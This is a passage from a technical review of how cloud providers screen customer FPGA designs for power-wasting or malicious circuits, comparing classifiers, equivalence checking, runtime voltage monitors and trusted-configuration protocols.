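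Even if all this is true, there is still a case for structural scanning. Most of the circuits that La and colleagues ran on AWS were already in the literature and, in their words, "rather trivial to implement". If a provider doesn't block them, anyone who reads the published papers could attack it. Blocking them also helps monitoring and sturdier power supplies work, because those can handle only moderate overloads.

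Structural scanners can also show why they rejected a design. *MaliGNNoma* argues that a bare verdict of "malicious" gives an analyst little insight or justification, and that a method should point to the part of the design responsible. A loop search does this automatically, because its output is the loop itself. Gnad and colleagues' tool also drew a diagram of the loop. If the scanner works from the customer's checkpoint, which keeps the original names, it can point an engineer to the relevant lines of source code, so someone who made the loop by accident can fix it quickly.

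## Classifiers trained on example designs

A classifier learns rules from examples instead of searching for listed structures. Researchers collect designs, label each one malicious or benign, and train the classifier by adjusting it until its answers match the labels. They hope it will learn patterns that nobody thought to list, including those shared by harmful designs made of ordinary parts.

A classifier's detection rate, or recall, is the share of malicious designs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of benign designs it flags. Papers often lead with accuracy, the share of all designs classified correctly, which combines these two rates and depends on the proportion of malicious designs in the test set.

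Most of the teams below measured these rates by cross-validation. They split their designs into, say, ten parts, trained the classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. The classifier is never tested on a design it trained on, but it may well have trained on very similar ones.

### Bitstreams as pictures

Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty (2023), in *Detection and Classification of Malicious Bitstreams for FPGAs in Cloud Computing*, treated the problem as image recognition. Their software reads a bitstream as a series of numbers, plots the series as a greyscale picture, and gives the picture to a convolutional neural network. The network slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a particular local pattern, and later layers combine the responses into a classification. This method doesn't require decoding the bitstream format.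 The researchers retrained the same network for another family of Xilinx chips, and it reached 95.7% accuracy on 28 test pictures.

The researchers started with 95 benign and 80 malicious bitstreams. All the malicious ones contained ring oscillators, circuits that oscillate by themselves. Because 175 bitstream images are a small dataset for a neural network, they added rotated and flipped copies, for a total of 314. In five-fold cross-validation, the network caught 97.08% of the malicious bitstreams and flagged 4.29% of the benign ones.

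The copies are a weak point because a flipped picture of a bitstream, unlike a flipped photograph of a cat, doesn't correspond to anything a customer could load. The paper also describes the copying before the cross-validation, so a picture may have been used for training and its mirror image for testing, which would make the test easier than it looks.

A detector that flags every ring oscillator also rejects legitimate random number generators. *Criticality Analysis of Ring Oscillators in FPGA Bitstreams*, by Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty, therefore adds a second stage that estimates severity. The first stage cuts the bitstream into 14 windows and checks each with its own classifier. The second uses a neural network to examine the frequency content of the suspicious windows. The system multiplies the two stages' confidence scores to get a number between 0 and 1, and counts anything above 0.7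 as critical. On 92 test bitstreams, it caught 28 of the 29 critical designs and cleared all 29 that used oscillators harmlessly. On a second chip, it cleared only 91.3% of the harmless ones. *Detection of Stealthy Bitstreams in Cloud FPGAs using Graph Convolutional Networks*, by the same researchers, uses a graph convolutional network to detect harmful circuits that are harder to find window by window.

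### Learning from the netlist

A picture of a bitstream obscures how the components connect. *MaliGNNoma* keeps the connections by working on the netlist, which the provider already has. Software converts the netlist into a graph whose nodes are signals, constants and operations, and whose arrows show which values depend on which. Each node starts with a label for one of 37 types. A graph neural network then updates every node from its neighbours:

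h_v(new) = MLP( h_v + Σ h_u )

Here h_v is the list of numbers that describes node v, the sum runs over the neighbours u of v, and MLP is a small trained neural network. After one round, a node's numbers reflect its immediate neighbours, and after two rounds they also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. The program adds up the numbers for all the nodes to describe the whole circuit, and a final stage labels the circuit malicious or benign. Two rounds worked best. With a third round, accuracy fell to about 77%, because each node had mixed in so much of its surroundings that the nodes looked nearly alike.

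The team built 68 malicious and 47 benign netlists and tested each one with a network that had not trained on it. The network misclassified two, flagging a benign encryption circuit and passing a malicious oscillator. The paper reports an accuracy of 98.24%. Training took about six hours, and classifying each netlist took a twentieth of a second.

A second program looks for the part of the graph that led to a malicious verdict, so that an engineer can inspect it. For 70% of the samples, that part was enough on its own to produce the same verdict. The program helps least with harmful designs built from encryption modules, because the whole circuit contributes to the harm.

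### Five numbers and three risk classes

By contrast, Nassar and colleagues' Meta-Scanner describes a circuit with only five numbers. A Xilinx bitstream consists of frames, the smallest blocks of configuration data that the chip can rewrite. Meta-Scanner calculates four of the numbers by comparing a design's frames with those of an empty bitstream for the same region. The fifth comes from the manufacturer's design software.

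| Feature | What it measures | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | How many of the frames in use have the same contents as another frame | Designs that copy one small block many times |
| Utilization | How many frames differ from the empty region | Large designs |
| Average frame frequency | How often each distinct frame occurs on average, divided by the count for the commonest | Heavy repetition, which pushes the value towards zero |
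| Standard deviation of frame frequency | How much those counts vary, divided by the same maximum | Repetitive circuits hidden among ordinary ones |
| Estimated power | The software's forecast of power use | Power-hungry designs with little repetition |

Some features catch harmful designs that others miss. The power forecast is nearly useless for designs that exploit glitches, but the classifier can detect them because they are repetitive. Harmful designs built from encryption modules repeat little, but the software correctly forecasts their high power draw.

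A random forest uses the five numbers to classify each design. It is a collection of decision trees, each of which classifies the design through a series of tests, such as whether repetition exceeds some value. The forest combines the trees' results by vote. Training chooses the tests and the cut-off values. Nassar and colleagues weighted a mistake on a high-risk design 200 times as heavily as one on a low-risk design during training, so the forest is biased towards classifying designs as high-risk.

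They made the 475 designs, 38% of them malicious, by combining and modifying 26 basic circuits, and loaded them onto a board to find out which attacks succeeded. Each design belongs to one of three classes, and the provider treats each class differently:

- Red designs contain an attack that works by itself. The provider never loads them.
- Yellow designs could crash the chip in combination with another demanding design. Some are weakened attacks, and others are honest circuits that happen to be large. The provider loads at most one per FPGA and tells its runtime defences which region to shut down if trouble starts.
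- Green designs are small and contain no known harmful structure. The provider can place them anywhere.

The scheme assumes multi-tenancy, so a limit of one yellow design per chip would change little on AWS today.

Meta-Scanner averaged 97.9% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. Nassar and colleagues estimated at most 84.0% for the earlier checkers without running them, by assuming that each one would catch every type of attack its inventors said it could and miss all the others. Speed is a clearer advantage. Extracting the features takes 1.6 seconds and classifying the design takes five milliseconds, after a place-and-route step that takes 27 minutes anyway.

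### A vote among components

Timekeepers, a tool that Fathy and colleagues presented in 2025, reads a timing file and doesn't need the netlist or the bitstream. The design software can produce this file after place-and-route, and it lists how long signals take to pass through each component and how early they must arrive. The idea is that a circuit must switch very fast to waste a lot of power, and that switching this fast tends to break the ordinary timing rules however the designer disguises the circuit.

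A single decision tree classifies each lookup table, memory block and arithmetic unit separately. Timekeepers rejects the whole design if the share classified as malicious exceeds a set threshold, which averages about 55%. This keeps it from rejecting a harmless design because of a few odd components.

Fathy and colleagues built 112 designs from 24 basic circuits, 11 of them malicious, and report 99.6% accuracy. Each sample was a single component, and the designs supplied thousands of them. The decision tree had also trained on other components from the same circuits. The result is therefore weaker than classifying 99.6% of new designs correctly.

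They also present the method as a way to protect customers' secrets. A trusted intermediary would compile the design, and the provider would see only the timing file and an encrypted bitstream. But the example timing file in their paper names the source and destination of a connection. A file with such an entry for every wire would reveal a good deal of the netlist, so the provider would have to remove detail from it for the privacy claim to hold.

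### Hidden alterations and screening during loading

All of these classifiers look for circuits that waste power. Other researchers look for hardware Trojans, which are small alterations hidden in an honest design to leak data or corrupt its results. The customer is usually the victim, and the alteration may involve only a few gates and draw hardly any extra current. Looking for Trojans helps to check whether the design is still the one the customer meant to submit, while finding a power-wasting circuit shows that the design could harm the hardware. The literature blurs the two, partly because Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty also call harmful oscillators "Trojans". *MaliGNNoma* explicitly distinguishes them and excludes Trust-Hub, the standard collection of Trojans, as irrelevant to its purpose.

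*Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) used that collection to train a random forest on how often each byte value occurs in a bitstream. With 122 samples, all variations on an encryption circuit and a serial port, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct.) Each prediction took about 3.35 seconds on a small development board.

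The follow-up, *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026), presents BLADEI, which checks a bitstream just before the chip loads it. BLADEI calculates 278 statistics about the file, runs a 4,096-byte sample through a convolutional network, and combines the statistics with the network's output. The team expanded the collection to 1,383 bitstreams from 23 benchmark circuits. BLADEI had an F1 score of 0.91 and caught 127 of the 134 altered designs in the test set. A single decision tree scored 0.90 in the same comparison, so the neural network contributed very little.

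BLADEI took 16.4 seconds per bitstream when it ran entirely in software on the board, and about 15 of those seconds were spent on the statistics. The team proposes a circuit that would calculate the statistics as the bitstream streams past, one byte per clock cycle. It estimates that this would take about 46 milliseconds for an average file of 3.86 megabytes, but it has not yet built the complete system. The final verdict would still take about 1.4 seconds in software, for a total of about 1.5 seconds. Cloud chips also have much larger bitstreams. Those in Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty's severity study are 129 megabytes, and at the circuit's estimated speed, calculating their statistics would take about 1.5 seconds.

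Such delays matter most on machines that swap circuits in and out while they work, or that accept finished bitstreams from outsiders.

### What a flag is worth

The detection rate is the chance that a malicious design gets flagged. A provider deciding what to do about a flagged design needs to know the chance that it is malicious, which also depends on how common malicious designs are.

The table applies the picture-based network's rates, 97.08% and 4.29%, to a hypothetical 100,000 designs received by a provider. Nobody has published the real share of malicious submissions, so the table compares an assumed share of 1 in 1,000 with the 38% in Meta-Scanner's collection.

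| | 1 in 1,000 malicious | 38% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious designs flagged | 100 × 0.9708 ≈ 97 | 38,000 × 0.9708 ≈ 36,890 |
| Benign designs flagged | 99,900 × 0.0429 ≈ 4,286 | 62,000 × 0.0429 ≈ 2,660 |
| Share of flagged designs that are malicious | 97 ÷ 4,383 ≈ 2% | 36,890 ÷ 39,550 ≈ 93% |

Both columns use the same classifier. In the test collection, where more than a third of the designs are malicious, nearly every design it flags is malicious. If only 1 in 1,000 designs were malicious, a provider that refused every flagged design would turn away about 44 honest customers for each attacker.

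In the second situation, the flags would still help in choosing which designs to inspect more closely, because they would narrow 100,000 designs to about 4,400 while keeping 97 of the 100 malicious ones. They would be a poor reason to reject anyone automatically.

If 1 in 1,000 designs is malicious, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. By a common rule of thumb, a team would have to test about 3,000 benign designs without a false alarm to be reasonably sure of a rate that low. Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty had 95 benign designs, and *MaliGNNoma* had 47.

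### Unfamiliar circuits

The collections also contain few distinct circuits. Meta-Scanner's 475 designs come from 26 basic circuits, Timekeepers' 112 from 24 and BLADEI's 1,383 from 23. *MaliGNNoma* has 21 versions of one type of oscillator, so when the team held one back for testing, up to 20 others were available for training. Good results under these conditions show that a classifier can recognise new versions of circuits it was trained on. They don't show whether it would detect a different kind of circuit, which an attacker who has read the literature may choose to use.

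Nassar and colleagues tested for this by removing every design that contained a given basic circuit, training on the rest, and then testing on the removed designs. Fathy and colleagues did the same with Timekeepers and put the averages side by side:

| | Accuracy, familiar circuits | Accuracy, unfamiliar circuits | Recall, unfamiliar circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Scanner | 97.9% | 77.3% | 67.5% |
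| Timekeepers | 99.6% | 74.9% | 76.7% |

Both tools lose more than 20 points of accuracy, though the rows are not strictly comparable because Timekeepers' figures seem to be per component, while Meta-Scanner's are per design. Both teams deserve credit for publishing the drop, since Fathy and colleagues found no other work in the field that included such a test.

Meta-Scanner's recall varied widely between types of attack, which its average does not show. For many of the circuits removed from the training set, recall stayed close to 100%. For example, it recognised a harmful design based on one encryption circuit after training only on attacks based on others. But recall was very low for a few types that had nothing similar in the training set, for example because they relied on a kind of component that no other attack used. The classifier can therefore recognise new attacks from a family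 it has trained on, but it may miss a new family.

Accuracy also drops when the classifier is used on designs built for another chip. Fathy and colleagues rebuilt 54 of their designs for an older Xilinx model and got 70.3% accuracy without retraining. They take this as evidence that the method carries over between platforms. It does to some extent, but guessing would score about 50%, since there were roughly equal numbers of malicious and benign designs.

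None of the teams tested designs that cloud customers had submitted. Nassar and colleagues explain that they could not get any. Providers keep submissions confidential, and the FPGA products on AWS's marketplace are mostly small components or finished systems whose circuits the buyer can't inspect. The benign examples therefore come largely from academic benchmarks, some dating from the 1980s. Real customers often fill a large chip with a single demanding application, so the false alarm rate in a working cloud could be quite different.

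Independent comparisons are missing too. Nassar is a co-author of the papers on *MaliGNNoma*, Meta-Scanner and Timekeepers, which use the same test board and many of the same benchmarks. Fathy and colleagues rank Timekeepers above its rivals by comparing its results with figures that other teams published for their own collections, and they filled in missing values by assuming test sets of 2,000 or 4,000 samples. Such a ranking is little help to a provider choosing a tool.

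### Retraining and graded responses

Nassar and colleagues accept that no checker can separate malicious from benign designs perfectly, especially when nobody has discovered the attack yet, but they argue that a classifier is easy to update. When a new type of attack appears, the provider adds examples to the training set and retrains Meta-Scanner in about two minutes, whereas an engineer has to write a new rule for a structural scanner. They also expect a provider to train on its earlier customers' designs, which would make up for the lack of realistic examples.

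This is an advantage once the provider has examples, which requires somebody to publish the attack or the provider to notice it, perhaps because machines have started to crash. The examples also need labels. Nassar and colleagues suggest loading unknown designs onto an FPGA to see what happens, but a design that behaves well in a trial may behave differently when its owner supplies other data.

With graded responses, a provider can tolerate many more false alarms than if every flag meant refusal, provided that the runtime defences are fast enough. An honest customer whose large design is labelled yellow can still run it. Meta-Scanner mostly confuses neighbouring classes, so a red design that it misjudges will probably be labelled yellow and monitored by the runtime defences. *MaliGNNoma* likewise describes its classifier as only the first of several layers of defence, and the sub-circuits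 that the classifier highlights give the next reviewer somewhere to start.

Nassar and colleagues also point out that the provider can combine the risk class with information that isn't in the design, such as the account's history. This could make flags much more reliable. By the arithmetic above, if 1 in 20 designs from a group of suspicious accounts were malicious, about 54% of the picture-based network's flags for that group would be correct, compared with 2% if 1 in 1,000 were malicious.

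## What can be known about a circuit without running it

A provider can add missing structures to a scanner's list and missing examples to a classifier's training set. But even a perfect reading of the design file would not fully show what harm a circuit would do, because that depends partly on things outside the file.

### What the file leaves out

Later inputs matter because a circuit uses much of its power when its wires switch between 0 and 1. Provelengios and colleagues give the standard formula:

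P = V² · f · C

Here V is the supply voltage, C the capacitance of the wires that switch, and f how often they switch. The chip and the layout largely determine V and C, but f also depends on the data, which the customer sends after the check and can change at any time. Nassar and colleagues note that some harmful designs made of ordinary modules disturb the power supply through particular input patterns. The same circuit may be harmless with other inputs.

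A provider that doesn't know what inputs a design will receive can assume the worst possible ones, as FPGADefender's glitch check does. If a design is too small to cause trouble even when everything in it switches at once, its inputs don't matter. Large designs nearly always look dangerous on that assumption, although most honest customers never come close to the worst case. A check that is safe whatever the inputs will therefore refuse many harmless designs.

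Designs that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, mainly under multi-tenancy. In the Meta-Scanner tests, two designs that were each too small to crash the board crashed it in 60 microseconds when they ran side by side. In another test, a weakened attack crashed the board after more than two minutes, but only because a large, benign design was running next to it. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,000 approved designs already make 499,500 pairs. The provider can instead limit the total risk on each chip, as Meta-Scanner does by allowing only one medium-risk design at a time.

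Electrical behaviour is harder to predict. A netlist describes wires that carry a 0 or a 1, and leaves out voltage, temperature and the quality of the board's power supply. A check of the finished layout can calculate timing under standard conditions, but it can't predict exactly when a particular board will fail. Provelengios and colleagues ran one design repeatedly on the same board, and it crashed the board in fewer than 1% of trials. A version about 4% larger crashed it every time.

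In *LoopBreaker*, a study of how to stop such attacks while they are happening, Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues write that designers can formally verify logical security but that physical threats are "much harder to assess". Some of their test settings caused no failures, and they could not explain why, even though they had the board to run tests on. A provider can leave a safety margin by refusing any design that comes close to being dangerous, but this would again turn away honest customers with demanding designs.

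Finally, partial reconfiguration lets someone change the circuit after it is loaded, and a check of the original file can't cover later changes. This is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the provider can keep the configuration machinery out of customers' reach. AWS tries to do this by refusing designs that use certain built-in blocks. But to show that the fix worked, the provider needs evidence from the chip.

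### A finite but enormous search

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, does not by itself rule out a program that checks designs reliably. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could always detect some forbidden behaviour. Someone could then write a program that runs a second program and does the forbidden thing only after the second one finishes. The checker would flag the first program exactly when the second one finishes, so it would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no method can do this for every program.

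This argument needs programs with unlimited memory, and a circuit doesn't have that. If a circuit has n storage bits, it has at most 2^n states, since each bit is either 0 or 1. A checker can start from the initial state, work out which states each possible input leads to, and repeat this for every new state until no more turn up. The process must end, because there are only finitely many states to find. It can then settle any question about the circuit's logic, such as whether a certain output can ever turn on. (This assumes that the circuit moves from state to state with a clock. A combinational loop may have no well-defined next state, so the provider would have to reject loops first.)

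The logical properties of a fixed circuit are therefore decidable in principle, but there are too many states to search in practice. The largest design that *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* (McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders) verifies has 11,588 flip-flops, which allow 2^11,588 states, or about 10^3,488. A circuit with 266 flip-flops already has more states than the observable universe has atoms, by the common estimate of around 10^80. The verified design is small by cloud standards. It has 13,164 lookup tables, is built for a chip family much older than the one AWS rents out, and uses none of the chip's memory blocks. Memory on the card would add billions more bits of state.

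Engineers rarely list states one at a time, however. To prove that a circuit never does something, they can show that it doesn't do so at the start and that no single clock tick can take it from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. This covers every state the circuit can reach, without checking each one separately. Chip designers prove many useful properties this way, although a person or a program often has to find extra facts about the circuit to complete the proof, and no known method is quick for every circuit. Undecidability is therefore a poor argument against checking FPGA designs. Their size is a better one, but how much it matters depends on which property the provider wants to prove.

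### No definition to check against

A proof also needs a precise statement, such as "this output never turns on." There is no agreed way to translate the vaguer statement "this circuit is harmless" into a claim about the circuit's states.

Nassar and colleagues labeled designs by whether they crashed their board. This is reasonable for a study, but a board with a sturdier power supply might have produced different labels. A provider can instead choose a precise proxy for safety, such as "contains no combinational loop" or "has an estimated switching rate below this limit". Software can check these properties, but the result is only as good as the proxy, and the earlier scanners show how much harm a ban on loops can miss.

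"Training a model" is even harder to define in terms of a circuit. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's numerical weights to improve its results, and hardware does this mostly by multiplying and adding, which it also does for many other purposes. A compute threshold is well defined, but it concerns only how much a chip computed, not why. Other researchers look for signs of training in physical measurements of running AI chips, which is also difficult.

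### Proving that two descriptions match

The lack of a definition matters much less when there is a trusted version of the design to compare with. Equivalence checking tests whether two descriptions of a circuit always give the same outputs for the same inputs. It can check whether the bitstream matches the netlist, or the netlist matches the source code, without a definition of harm.

The usual method avoids searching all the states by pairing each flip-flop in one description with its counterpart in the other, then proving that the logic feeding each pair computes the same function. This splits the problem into many smaller ones. The pairing is the hard part, because design software moves, merges and removes flip-flops to make circuits faster or smaller, and a netlist recovered from a bitstream has lost nearly all of its names.

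Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021), in *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, tried three kinds of comparison at Brigham Young University. Two covered a single trusted module inside a larger design, and the third covered the whole bitstream.

| What they compared | Designs tested | Deliberate alterations | Result | Average extra space on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layout of one module | 53 modules | 12 per module | Caught all | 4.7% |
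| Logic of one module | 53 modules | 2 per module | Caught all | 2.8% |
| Logic of the whole bitstream | 17 designs | 20 per design | Caught all that changed the circuit's function | About 15% |

The extra space results from stopping the software from optimising freely. Even when the team supplied a module with its layout already fixed, the software sometimes swapped the inputs of lookup tables near the module's edge. Most of the modules failed the layout comparison until the team prevented these swaps.

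Both module comparisons work only if the design software accurately reports what it built, and neither can detect changes made to the bitstream afterwards. Comparing the logic alone also ignores placement and timing, so a module would pass even if a compromised tool had spread its parts so far apart that signals arrive late. The layout comparison catches this, but the supplier has to prepare a finished layout for a particular chip and position.

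For the bitstream comparison, the team used the same small Lattice chips as Gnad and colleagues. At first, only 12% of unaltered designs passed. The team then started putting each design through Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, before giving it to the manufacturer's software. It also chose the manufacturer's other synthesis option, which seemed to change the design less, and switched to a checker made for FPGAs. After these changes, every unaltered design passed.

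This is an impressive improvement, but the successful comparison starts from the netlist that Yosys produced, not the engineer's source code. A user must therefore trust Yosys or inspect its output. Cahill and colleagues point out that Yosys's source code is at least open to inspection, unlike that of the manufacturer's software.

The comparisons were also slow. Unaltered designs took between 3 and 308 seconds, even though the largest had only a few thousand lookup tables. Altered designs took up to five hours on average, and a few comparisons had not finished after more than a week, possibly because the checker had to rule out every way of pairing the flip-flops. The delay is less of a drawback for a user, who can treat an unusually long comparison as a warning, but a cloud provider with customers waiting would still want a quicker answer.

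McKendrick and colleagues, also at Brigham Young, made the problem easier by comparing structure instead of function. Their program starts with the original netlist and repeats the changes that the manufacturer's software makes when fitting a design onto the chip, such as merging two small lookup tables into one. These changes preserve the circuit's function. The result should have exactly the same components and connections as the netlist recovered from the bitstream.

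The program then matches the two netlists piece by piece. It starts with the chip's external pins, whose names are known. For each component in one netlist, it lists the components in the other that have the same type, settings and connections to wires it has already matched. If there is only one candidate, it pairs the two components and uses their wires to narrow the remaining choices. If there is none, the designs differ. A final pass checks every component and connection again.

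The program relies on the manufacturer's software to report its own changes. A false report can't make a bad bitstream pass, because the program would then build the wrong structure and the comparison would fail.

McKendrick and colleagues used the program to verify 42 designs for Xilinx chips, the largest in about four minutes. They also made 100 random alterations to each design, 4,200 in all, and the program caught every one. It failed to verify another 13 designs because of faults or gaps in the outside tools that read netlists and decode bitstreams. Larger designs were more likely to use a feature these tools didn't support.

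In the worst case, the comparison time grows with the square of the design's size. At that rate, a design with a million lookup tables would take about 16 days. The team expects real designs to take much less time, and the program is written in Python, which is slow. So the lack of support for newer chips is probably a bigger obstacle to using it in a cloud.

The program also ignores circuitry connected to neither the inputs nor the outputs of the design, and such circuitry could waste power. A provider would therefore need a structural scanner as well.

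More fundamentally, a harmful design passes if the bitstream is a faithful copy of it. Both Brigham Young teams assume that somebody has already vetted the customer's source or netlist, and they prove only that the bitstream matches it. That matters most to customers who worry about compromised tools, but even they can't use the method on AWS at present, because AWS doesn't give them the bitstream.

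### Monitoring the chip while it runs

The main way to address the limits of static checking is to monitor the chip while it runs. This doesn't require predicting what inputs will arrive or how two designs will interact, because the monitor measures the voltage they produce. But the voltage sensors that manufacturers build into recent FPGAs take readings only about once a millisecond, and an attack can crash a board in a small fraction of that time.

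Provelengios and colleagues built faster sensors from the FPGA's own logic. Each sensor contains an oscillator much like the circuits that scanners reject in customer designs, and it slows when the voltage drops. A processor on the chip reads the sensors every 5 microseconds and compares each region's total reading with its normal value. If the total falls too far, the processor stops the clock in that region and leaves the other regions running.

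Finding the source of a voltage drop takes many sensors, because the drop spreads across the chip. In tests with randomly chosen sensors, the estimated location fell outside the attacking circuit with 10 sensors and began to fall inside it with 50 or more. The final system only had to choose among four large regions, and 36 evenly spaced sensors were enough. They took up less than 0.1% of the chip's logic.

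The team launched the same attack 1,000 times, and the system stopped it every time. The system took 9.95 microseconds on average to find the region and stop its clock. According to the paper, it must respond within 21 microseconds to prevent a crash. Later papers combine the two figures into a range of 9.9 to 21 microseconds for locating an attacker.

*Nonintrusive and Adaptive Monitoring for Locating Voltage Attacks in Virtualized FPGAs* takes a similar approach, but the shell places the customers' designs first, then fits sensors around them. This method found the attacker in every experiment.

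Stopping the clock does not stop a circuit that oscillates by itself. LoopBreaker stops an attack in about 1.5 microseconds by sending a short command that disconnects all the wires in the region. Overwriting the region with an empty design took about 200 microseconds in the LoopBreaker experiments. To reach the 1.5-microsecond speed, the region must be known beforehand, because selecting one takes hundreds of microseconds.

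| Event | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| LoopBreaker stops an attack in a region selected beforehand | About 1.5 |
| Provelengios and colleagues' system finds a region and stops its clock | 9.95 on average |
| Fastest crash in the Meta-Scanner tests | 12 |
| Overwriting a region with an empty design | About 200 |

The comparison is rough because the teams used different chips and attacks, but it still shows how little time there is to stop an attack. Finding the attacker and then disabling the region with LoopBreaker would be too slow, because the selection step alone takes longer than most crashes. Larger attacks can also crash a chip sooner than the 12 microseconds in the table.

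This is why a runtime monitor needs a static check. If the provider allows only one medium-risk design on each chip, it can select that design's region in advance and have LoopBreaker ready. The static check only has to identify which design to watch, not prove that it is dangerous. A provider that rents the whole chip to one customer already knows which design to stop, although a design that fills the chip may also crash it faster.

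Static checks also catch attacks that are too fast or too strong for the monitor to stop. The crashes that LoopBreaker could not prevent came from the most powerful type of circuit in its tests, which static checks detect easily. LoopBreaker stopped all the crashes from another type that is harder to detect in advance.

Neither monitor reliably protects a neighbour's results. Voltage drops can cause wrong values well before they cause a crash, and most of these faults occurred too quickly for even LoopBreaker to stop. Its sensors detected every attack that caused such faults, so the provider could warn the affected customers, who could repeat their work from a saved point. Repeating the work is acceptable for a long calculation, but it doesn't help if a faulty result has already leaked a secret key.

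The monitors have other limitations. Provelengios and colleagues tested only one hostile customer at a time, and their system may miss disturbances shorter than 5 microseconds. Its alarm threshold also needs adjusting when the temperature changes. *NonSense (2026)* questions more generally whether on-chip sensors can be trusted throughout an attack.

A circuit that only measures its neighbour's voltage may draw too little power for these monitors to detect, so the provider still has to find the sensor before loading the design.

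## Prototypes that tie the checked design to the loaded one

A provider has to read a design to search it for hidden sensors, but some customers want to keep their designs secret. A good circuit takes a lot of work to develop and test, and anyone who holds the checkpoint can copy it. *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues, 2021) calls this conflict a paradox. Customers want to encrypt their bitstreams before uploading them, but providers refuse encrypted bitstreams because they could contain circuits that damage or disable the chip.

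Encryption alone is fairly easy, because many FPGAs can decrypt a bitstream internally with a key stored on the chip. Manufacturers designed this feature for companies that load the key in a secure building and then ship the product. In *FPGAs for Trusted Cloud Computing* (2012), Eguro and Venkatesan proposed using it to protect cloud customers from an untrusted system administrator. But as Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues point out in *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment* (2023), the 2012 scheme keeps out harmful circuits only if a trusted third party compiles and inspects every design. Later proposals are meant to replace that third party with hardware.

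### Checks inside an enclave

Zeitouni, Vliegen and their co-authors use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Intel's version for processors is called SGX, and the program it protects is called an enclave.

The customer first checks that the chip is genuine. The FPGA manufacturer supplies a trusted shell and a set of challenges for the chip's physical unclonable function, which serves as its fingerprint. If the chip gives the right responses, it is the one the manufacturer recorded. The customer's design then goes to an enclave on the provider's machine, which runs the design checks. The provider learns whether the design passed but doesn't see it. Finally, the chip decrypts the bitstream and loads it. The protocol also hashes the chip's entire configuration, so it covers what the chip holds as well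 as the file sent to it.

In the prototype, the trusted shell took up less than 1% of the FPGA on a Xilinx VCU118 board. The main overhead comes from the enclave, because SGX slows down the work inside it. Panoff and colleagues report that compilation took 3.21 times as long as normal. At that rate, the 27-minute place-and-route step in the Meta-Scanner tests would take almost an hour and a half.

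Both sides have to trust Intel and the FPGA manufacturer. Zeitouni and colleagues call their trust assumptions reasonable, but the manufacturer has to stay involved after it sells the chip, which Panoff and colleagues consider impractical. They also object that the enclave examines only the final bitstream. Some checks, such as Timekeepers, need earlier stages of the design or files that the design software produces along the way.

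*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022) cites a series of vulnerabilities that directly compromised SGX. The enclave runs on the provider's machine, so a compromise mainly threatens the customer, whose design the provider could then read.

### Checks on the customer's own computer

Panoff and colleagues move the checks to the customer's side. Their protocol has the unwieldy name DecryptStrapper and Dually Leveraged Deployment, or DS+DLD. It needs a root of trust at each end, meaning a component that everyone has to trust because it vouches for the others. One is in the customer's computer and the other is on the FPGA. The protocol works as follows:

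1. The customer starts the computer from a small program supplied by the provider, which only compiles and checks designs. The computer's root of trust keeps a running hash of what the machine executes, and shuts the machine down if anything unapproved runs.
2. The provider confirms the program's certificate and sends its design rules, encrypted so that only the program can read them.
3. The program compiles the design and applies the rules at four stages, from the source code to the finished bitstream. Each rule gives a 1 or a 0.
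4. The program hashes the list of results, combines this hash with the hash of the bitstream, and encrypts the bitstream. The customer sends the combined value and the encrypted bitstream to the provider.
5. The provider knows what results a harmless design should give, and uses them to extract the bitstream's hash from the combined value.
6. The root of trust on the FPGA uses the extracted hash as a key to decrypt the bitstream, then hashes the result. It loads the design only if the two hashes match.

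The combination in step 4 uses the operation XOR (⊕), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same number twice cancels out, so the provider can undo the combination if it has the right results:

C = H(results) ⊕ H(bitstream)

C ⊕ H(expected results) = H(bitstream), if the results are as expected

Real hashes have 256 bits, but this example uses four. Suppose the bitstream's hash is 0110 and the expected results hash to 1010. A harmless design produces C = 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100, and the provider calculates 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110, the bitstream's hash. If a harmful design breaks a rule and its results hash to 0011, C is 0101 and the provider gets 1111. The FPGA can't decrypt the bitstream with the wrong hash, so it doesn't load the design and alerts the provider.

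The provider now has a hash that is also a decryption key, so the protocol adds a second layer of encryption. The key for this layer is a random number that the FPGA's root of trust shares only with the customer. Because this key is used for only one session, the provider also can't load the design again later.

A customer who learned the expected results could attach a passing result to some other bitstream, so the provider encrypts the rules and should change them from one session to the next. Panoff and colleagues also recommend including rules that a harmless design is supposed to break, which makes the expected results harder to guess. Because of this secrecy, an honest customer who wires a loop by accident learns only that the chip refused the design. The provider can't easily explain why, because a wrong hash doesn't reveal which rule caused it.

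Panoff and colleagues estimate that DS+DLD is 1.06 to 3 times faster than Trusted Configuration, the closest alternative, when compilation is included, and up to 1.5 times faster when it is not. They counted the cryptographic operations in each protocol and multiplied them by the time each one takes, rather than timing a working system. The operation times came from their own measurements for processors and mostly from published figures for FPGAs. Most of the advantage comes from compiling outside SGX, so it grows with compile time. It is largest for a 400-kilobyte bitstream that takes an hour to compile and smallest for a 400-megabyte bitstream that takes a minute.

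Customers must trust the root of trust on the FPGA not to reveal the loaded design, and both sides must trust the authority that issues the certificates. Customers don't have to trust the provider's program completely, because it has no direct internet connection and they can compile the same design separately and compare the two bitstreams. That comparison works only if the design software produces an identical file each time.

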